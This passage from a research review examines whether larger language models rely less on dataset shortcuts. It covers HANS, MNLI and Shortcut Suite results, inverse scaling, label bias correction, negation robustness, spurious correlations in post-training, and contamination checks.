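A small model that cannot memorize makes the errors of whichever rule it follows. When both groups count equally, the genuine cue is clearly better. A large model can fit all the training data with either rule by memorizing the exceptions. If training favours the solution that requires less memorizing, the large model will follow the shortcut and memorize 20 exceptions. It will then be wrong on new counterexamples, because memorized answers do not carry over to them.

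Giving counterexamples more weight does not solve this problem. Once the model fits an example almost perfectly, the example's loss is close to zero, so even a large weight changes very little.

The outcome depends on three things:

- **How rare the counterexamples are.** If the shortcut were wrong in 200 of the 1,000 examples, following it would require more memorizing than following the genuine cue.
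- **How noisy the genuine cue is.** If it were wrong only 1% of the time, it would leave about 10 exceptions, fewer than the shortcut.
- **Whether the model fits the exceptions at all.** A model that stops training earlier, or has too few parameters, cannot combine a shortcut with memorized answers.

Discarding data can help where reweighting fails. If only 20 regular examples were kept alongside the 20 counterexamples, the shortcut would still have 20 exceptions, but the genuine cue would have about four. However, the model would then train on 40 examples instead of 1,000.

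Overlap counterexamples in MNLI are rare enough for this mechanism to apply, but it does not seem to be the main effect in well-pretrained models. If RoBERTa-base had only memorized the counterexamples during its later epochs, its accuracy on new ones would not have risen from 9.7% to 76.8%. Pretraining likely limits the mechanism by making the genuine cue less noisy. The mechanism is a greater concern when pretraining has not supplied good features for the task.

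### Nineteen models with up to 13 billion parameters

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are small by current standards. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models from five families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They collected the combinations of training and test data that 177 papers had used to study robustness, and kept 101 of them. They trained every model for three epochs and used three seeds for all but the largest.

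Fourteen of the combinations no longer seem difficult, because in each, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points out-of-distribution. Most of these did not require a large model. For example, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored 90.8% on the critics' reviews it was trained on and 90.2% on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

This test is lenient because only one of the 19 models has to succeed. Some of the combinations also provide little evidence about shortcuts. For example, the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 91.5% on MNLI after training on it and 90.2% on SNLI, which has many of the same artifacts.

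Other combinations remained hard at every size. Models trained on MNLI did much worse on inference about dialogue, and no question-answering model both scored above 90 and did about as well on other datasets. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 92.1% on the Quora question pairs but only 50.8% on PAWS.

For each challenge set, Gupta and colleagues reported the best score among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. The table compares these scores with those of a single T5 model trained on WANLI, an NLI dataset made by crowdworkers and a language model. ANLI is the Adversarial NLI set, and Breaking NLI tests simple inferences about word meanings.

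| Test | Best model trained on SNLI, MNLI or QNLI (%) | T5, 11 billion parameters, trained on WANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 97.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 79.1 |
| ANLI, first round | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, hard items | 85.5 | 74.1 |
| MNLI, hard matched items | 88.4 | 79.3 |
| Breaking NLI | 97.9 | 78.3 |

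The near-perfect score on lexical overlap confirms what Bandel and colleagues found for RoBERTa-large. They tested only that heuristic and warned against broader claims. Scores on the other two heuristics are lower, probably because MNLI contains few counterexamples to them.

Larger models did not reliably score higher on these items. DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer encoder with 435 million parameters, had the best constituent score. The best subsequence score came from a three-billion-parameter T5 rather than the largest one.

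Each heuristic accounts for a third of HANS, so none of these models can have averaged more than 80.1% overall. The paper's overall figure of 98.9% cannot be right and appears to repeat the lexical overlap score. Bhargava and colleagues had already reached about 80% with RoBERTa-large. The set-ups differ, but there is no sign that models more than 30 times as large do better.

Changing the training data had a much larger effect on the subsequence items, where the model trained on WANLI scored 27.5 points higher than the best of the others. Gupta and colleagues call this model more robust on several challenge sets because its scores there are closer to its in-distribution accuracy, but that accuracy was only 78.3%. On the hard SNLI and MNLI items, it was 9 to 11 points less accurate than the best model trained on the older datasets. WANLI seems to work well against the HANS shortcuts and on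 ANLI, but not on every test.

### Basic skills

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether models that recognize duplicate questions have the skills the task requires. They used CheckList, a collection of simple tests generated from templates, with 53 tests for this task. In one, a model has to classify "Is Adam Ward a historian?" and "Is Adam Ward an aspiring historian?" as different questions.

All 19 models scored above 89% on the Quora question pairs. On CheckList, the scores varied much more and were as low as 51% for OPT with 125 million parameters. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests and below 60% on 15% to 35% of them.

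Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several individual tests, accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, did not improve on the largest T5.

On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%. In one, the model must decide whether "How can I become less hopeful?" means the same as "How can I become more hopeless?" In another, one question in a pair has an irrelevant sentence about a pet cat, and the other has one about a pet monkey. These failures do not all come from one shortcut, but they show that high accuracy on the original task is a poor guide to whether a large model has learned it properly.

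### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. On ordinary new data, larger models usually get more answers right, but their scores fall about as much as those of smaller models. On a challenge set that targets one shortcut, a larger model can improve on a smaller one by far more than its in-distribution accuracy would suggest, as RoBERTa-large did on lexical overlap, or it can show no improvement, as on PAWS.

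Better pretraining also helped, at least as much as tripling the model's size. After six epochs, replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items from 43.5% to 76.8%. Replacing BERT-base with BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters, raised it only to 68.0%.

The much larger models that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned on 128 MNLI examples may have done so poorly on HANS because they had so little task data. Even if the full training set contains 727 counterexamples, the higher count, a random sample of 128 examples has only about a 21% chance of including any. Most of these models were probably fine-tuned without a single full-overlap example that contradicted the overlap shortcut. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size when the training data includes counterexamples and training lasts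 long enough for a model to learn from them.

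## Model size in prompted and post-trained language models

Most people now prompt large language models instead of fine-tuning them on a task's dataset. This removes one source of shortcuts, but others remain. Pretraining text contains its own patterns and perhaps copies of the test sets. A prompt can include solved examples that share an artifact. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can also teach shortcuts and may use the same task datasets. For example, FlanV2, a collection of tasks written as instructions, includes a version of SNLI.

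Awadalla and colleagues found that prompted models were unusually robust in question answering. Results for natural language inference are more mixed, and one widely cited conclusion is that larger models rely more on shortcuts.

### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached that conclusion in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* using Shortcut Suite, a set of tests they built. The suite has 3,000 ordinary MNLI items, with equal numbers of each label, and 3,000 HANS items for each of the three heuristics. Other tests add an irrelevant negation to the hypothesis, add phrases such as "red is red" in different positions, or rewrite the premise in the style of the Bible.

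The researchers tested eight models with four kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained no examples, and few-shot prompts contained three solved MNLI examples. Both came in two versions, one that asked only for an answer and one that asked the model to reason step by step first. The table shows some of the results for the answer-only prompts, with HANS scores averaged over the three heuristics.

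| Model | Examples | MNLI (%) | HANS, shortcut right (%) | HANS, shortcut wrong (%) | All of HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.1 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 54.3 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Three | 40.2 | 58.6 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Three | 59.1 | 92.4 | 24.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Three | 57.8 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
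| Llama 3 8B | None | 62.2 | 83.9 | 59.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 74.5 | 92.6 | 49.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 | None | 85.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |

Among the Llama 2 models prompted without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model was by far the worst where the shortcut is wrong, and the 70-billion-parameter model was the best. These results do not show that reliance on shortcuts grows with size. The Llama 3 results support that claim better, as the larger model scored 12 points higher on MNLI but 10 points lower where the shortcut is wrong. Its losses came from the subsequence and constituent items, while on lexical overlap it beat the smaller model (96.8% against 89.2%).

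With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on cases where the overlap shortcut is wrong fell steadily with model size, from 56.0% to 2.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model is a poor starting point for this trend because it scored only 40.2% on MNLI, and a small heuristic gap means little in a model that weak. The step from 13 to 70 billion parameters is better evidence because the two models were about equally accurate on MNLI, but the larger one followed the shortcut much more often.

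Asking for reasoning changed this result. With both examples and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on items where the shortcut is wrong was 38.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model, 40.3% for the middle one and 52.9% for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. Without reasoning, the largest model had scored 2.8% on the same kind of items, so its failure was partly due to the prompt.

GPT-4 did far better on HANS than any Llama 2 model, although OpenAI has not published its size. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested the newer GPT-4o without examples in the prompt, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Their prompt differed from Shortcut Suite's, so the lower HANS score does not show that GPT-4o is worse than GPT-4. Bhargava and colleagues got about the same HANS score, 80% to 82%, from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model.

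### Shortcuts in the prompt

Solved examples in a prompt can introduce a shortcut that the model would not otherwise use. If every positive review ends with the same symbol, the model may associate that symbol with the positive label. Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted triggers such as letters and signs in the examples given to GPT-2 and OPT models and found that larger models were more likely to use the triggers. One plausible reason is that larger models are better at learning patterns from a prompt, whether useful or accidental.

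The examples in Shortcut Suite came from MNLI and had no planted trigger, but they still strengthened the overlap shortcut. Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with examples from the shortcut datasets instead. These are its HANS scores, again averaged over the three heuristics.

| Examples given to GPT-3.5 | Shortcut right (%) | Shortcut wrong (%) | All of HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
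| From MNLI | 93.8 | 23.8 | 58.8 |
| From the shortcut datasets | 83.4 | 60.5 | 72.0 |

In Yuan and colleagues' tests on shortcut datasets, the more relevant examples raised seven of the nine scores above the zero-shot level and lowered the other two by 2 and 5 points. Most of these results contradict the paper's conclusion that even the more relevant examples left performance below the zero-shot level.

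The source of the examples may also explain why Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models on five NLI datasets, including HANS. Without examples, all the models did poorly on HANS, but even one example helped considerably. With examples, the larger models were clearly more accurate. The examples apparently came from the same dataset as the test items, so a HANS prompt could show the model what HANS items are like. The models also had no post-training, unlike the Llama chat models in Shortcut Suite.

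Together, these studies suggest that large models learn readily from examples, which helps when the examples match the test but can hurt when those examples share an artifact that the test reverses.

### Inverse scaling

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) collected 11 such tasks through a public contest. Its explanations include that a task can contain an easier "distractor" task, which a larger model may learn to solve instead of the intended one, and that examples in the prompt can be correct but misleading. In both cases, the model's behavior resembles the shortcut learning described in research on dataset artifacts.

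*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) tested the same tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as any in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell with model size at first and then rose.

Accuracy can follow a U-shaped curve as model size increases if small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and the largest models can do the real task. Llama 2's zero-shot results on HANS have this shape, but three models are too few to establish a curve. A decline in accuracy over a limited range of sizes is a poor basis for predicting how larger models will perform.

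### When a model favours one answer

Prompted models often overuse one answer whatever the input, and on HANS this can look like reliance on a shortcut. With three examples in the prompt, the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 scored 100% on every HANS set where the shortcut is right and 0% on every set where it is wrong. Its heuristic gap was therefore 100 points, but it also scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI items, so it was probably answering "entailment" to nearly everything.

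A bias against answering "entailment" can make a model look robust on HANS. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B scored 82.0% on items where the shortcut is wrong, almost as high as GPT-4. It scored 53.5% on items where the shortcut is right, against 96.4% for GPT-4. Mistral answered "neutral" too often on ordinary items, and "neutral" counts as non-entailment on HANS.

Min and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt. Its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o more likely to answer "non-entailment". Models usually answer "entailment" too often on HANS, so this shift raised the score without improving inference.

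Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, correct for such biases by centring the scores. If s_ik is the model's score for answer k on item i, and there are N items, the centred score is

c_ik = s_ik − (1/N) Σ_j s_jk

The corrected prediction is the answer with the highest centred score. The table shows an invented example with two items and log-probabilities as scores.

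| Item | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Raw answer | Centred "yes" | Centred "no" | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −1.1 | Yes | 0.10 | −0.15 | Yes |
| B | −0.6 | −0.8 | Yes | −0.10 | 0.15 | No |

The model's raw answer is "yes" for both items, but its scores distinguish them. Centring recovers this information without using the correct labels. It works best when the labels are fairly balanced, since it would wrongly change some answers if "yes" were correct for every item.

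Centring the scores can make a large difference. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same label for 87% of them. It kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy when judged by its raw answers, but 49% with centred scores. More than a third of the apparent loss was therefore a shift towards one label rather than a loss of information.

### Negation

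GPT-4's good results on HANS did not extend to every test in Shortcut Suite. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI items fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Llama 2 13B's accuracy barely changed, going from 54.3% to 54.6%. GPT-4 lost accuracy only because it had started so much higher.

GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on these items, which suggests that it was using negation as a shortcut. The test may exaggerate this effect, because a model that applies the definition of entailment strictly might reject the idea that a premise about a picnic entails anything about the colour green. If GPT-4 had rejected every entailment for this reason and kept its usual accuracy on the other labels, it would have scored about 57%. One of the added statements, "history never change", is also not generally true. Irrelevant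 text without negation, such as "red is red" repeated several times, also lowered GPT-4's score, to 67.4%.

Adding similar statements to film reviews had much less effect, and the effect was smaller in larger Llama 2 models. When the models had to judge whether a review was positive, the added negation lowered Llama 2's score by 8.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 4.1 at 13 billion and 0.7 at 70 billion. It lowered GPT-4's score by 2.8 points. The claim that larger models use shortcuts more therefore does not hold for every task, even within Shortcut Suite.

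Negation is harder when it changes the meaning. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made small changes to items from six tasks, such as misspelling a word, replacing it with a synonym or negating a statement. They checked whether each change also changed the correct answer. Their measure of instability is

U = (100/N) Σ |m_i − o_i|

where o_i is 1 if the model gets the original item right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and m_i is the same for the modified item. U is therefore the percentage of items on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The results below are for school mathematics problems, with about 100 items per change.

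| Change to the problem | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Different word or concept | 12 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Average of 13 changes | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters helped as much with concepts and style as with spelling, although Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. Negation is the clear exception to these gains, and going from 70 to 405 billion parameters brought no further improvement on average.

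Part of the benefit of size may come from solving the problems more reliably. If a model has the same chance p of solving each version of a problem, and its successes are independent, U will be 2p(1 − p) even if the changes have no effect. U is then 18% at p = 0.90 but about 6% at p = 0.97.

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, which reason before answering, had the lowest instability on negated mathematics problems, but they had no such advantage on other tasks. On an instruction-following test, negation affected 23% of items for both models, about the same as for models without this kind of reasoning. When models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, negation affected 22.4% of items for GPT-5 and 30.6% for R1, compared with 21.4% to 24.5% for the others. Warning GPT-5 that an item had been modified did not consistently improve its results.

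### Correlations planted in further training

Researchers can test the effect of post-training more directly by planting a pattern in the training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 models on facts such as which country a city is in, using a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact. They then tested the models on each fact with either its own pattern or one from an unrelated kind of fact. The table gives accuracy for the versions of OLMo 2 that had already learned to follow instructions.

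| Model size | Own pattern (%) | Pattern from another domain (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 42 | 51 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 41 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 54 |

A larger model did not rely less on the grammatical pattern. Replacing words with antonyms barely changed the score as long as the grammar stayed the same. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 93% with either synonyms or antonyms.

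However, the models have little else to use, because the sentences describe every link in deliberately neutral terms, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". Paris could be associated with France, Europe or many other things, and the grammatical pattern helps to show which answer is correct in the training data. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes learn such a pattern, but not that they would use it instead of a clear statement of the question.

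The effect also appeared with more natural prompts. OLMo 2 7B scored 61% on SNLI-based items when the prompt used synonyms in a familiar pattern, and 46% with patterns from other tasks. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger and newer model, fell only from 84% to 81%. The models differ in much more than size, so this comparison cannot show what caused the improvement.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared training methods as well as sizes. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

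loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a response, π₀ is that probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If preferred responses usually contain a date and rejected ones do not, making dates more likely lowers the loss even when the dates are irrelevant. A third method, KTO, also trains on good and bad responses but does not need them in pairs.

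The researchers planted nine patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data and trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one of the most damaging cases, the preferred answer to a question about a document was always "no answer" in the affected examples. The table shows accuracy on normal questions with 10% and 90% of the training data affected.

| Training method | 3 billion (%) | 8 billion (%) | 70 billion (%) |
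|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2 → 12.2 | 48.2 → 13.3 | 47.2 → 7.0 |
| DPO | 26.7 → 26.9 | 31.3 → 25.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 |
| KTO | 28.2 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 6.9 | 34.1 → 31.2 |

The largest model lost the most under supervised fine-tuning but the least with KTO. Shuieh and colleagues call the effect of size inconclusive, which seems right, particularly because each figure comes from one trained model.

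Some of the apparent robustness in this study also has a simpler explanation, which is that it was measured by accuracy. Planting words or dates in good responses changed accuracy by no more than 6 points. But a model could add an irrelevant date to every answer and still be correct, so accuracy does not show whether it learned the pattern. Counting the unnecessary dates would have been a better test.

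### What remains when the nouns are gone

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models without planting anything. They reasoned that a person cannot reliably judge many NLI items after someone has removed all the nouns, whereas a model that relies on words such as "not" or "never" still can. They measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered items − chance) / (accuracy on original items − chance)

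They tested eight language models in 2026, along with fine-tuned encoders. Besides MNLI, they used Adversarial NLI, which has fewer easy clues.

| Model | R on MNLI without nouns (%) | R on Adversarial NLI without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 |

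The two OLMo models are best for comparing sizes because they were trained on the same data. The larger one was 10 points more accurate on the original Adversarial NLI items, but both kept nearly the same share of their accuracy when nouns were removed from MNLI. Results depended much more on the choice of dataset than on model size.

Grok 4.7 was the only model that kept a similar share on both datasets, and the only one that reasoned before answering. Its results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it is a single model and the results come from raw answers to the first 400 items of each dataset. The study does not include HANS, and R does not measure reliance on word overlap.

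A high R can also come from knowledge rather than shortcuts. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most frequent answer, so the models had probably already learned many of the answers.

### Could the models have seen the tests?

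MNLI and HANS have been on the internet for years, so a model might have memorized items from them. This contamination could make a larger model look more robust if it memorizes more of its training data.

Madaan and colleagues checked for contamination in two models they trained themselves, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each test item, they calculated the share of its words that belonged to an eight-word sequence also found in the training data. They then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on items with little or no overlap. They found almost no HANS items in the training data, and contamination did not noticeably raise scores on the other NLI datasets.

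This is reassuring about those two models but less so about others. Commercial models have different training data, which outsiders usually cannot search. Matching exact sequences also misses paraphrases, and HANS has so few templates that a model could learn them without seeing the test items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo version. They found text from the premises of 21% of MNLI items and about 70% of items in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. If familiarity explained why models did so well on MNLI without nouns, MNLI should have had the higher percentage. When the researchers altered the items, accuracy fell about as much on those with premise text found in the training data as on the rest.

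For their strongest test, they took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write new hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided known clues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives R for 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the clues.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style (%) | No nouns, no clues (%) | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style (%) | Only nouns and verbs, no clues (%) |
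|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items, which none of them could have memorized. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. This is good evidence that current models can use the same clues as the classifiers of 2018.

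It does not show that the models depend on those clues. With complete sentences, every model correctly answered 93% to 98% of the items without the clues. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most items had only one annotator.
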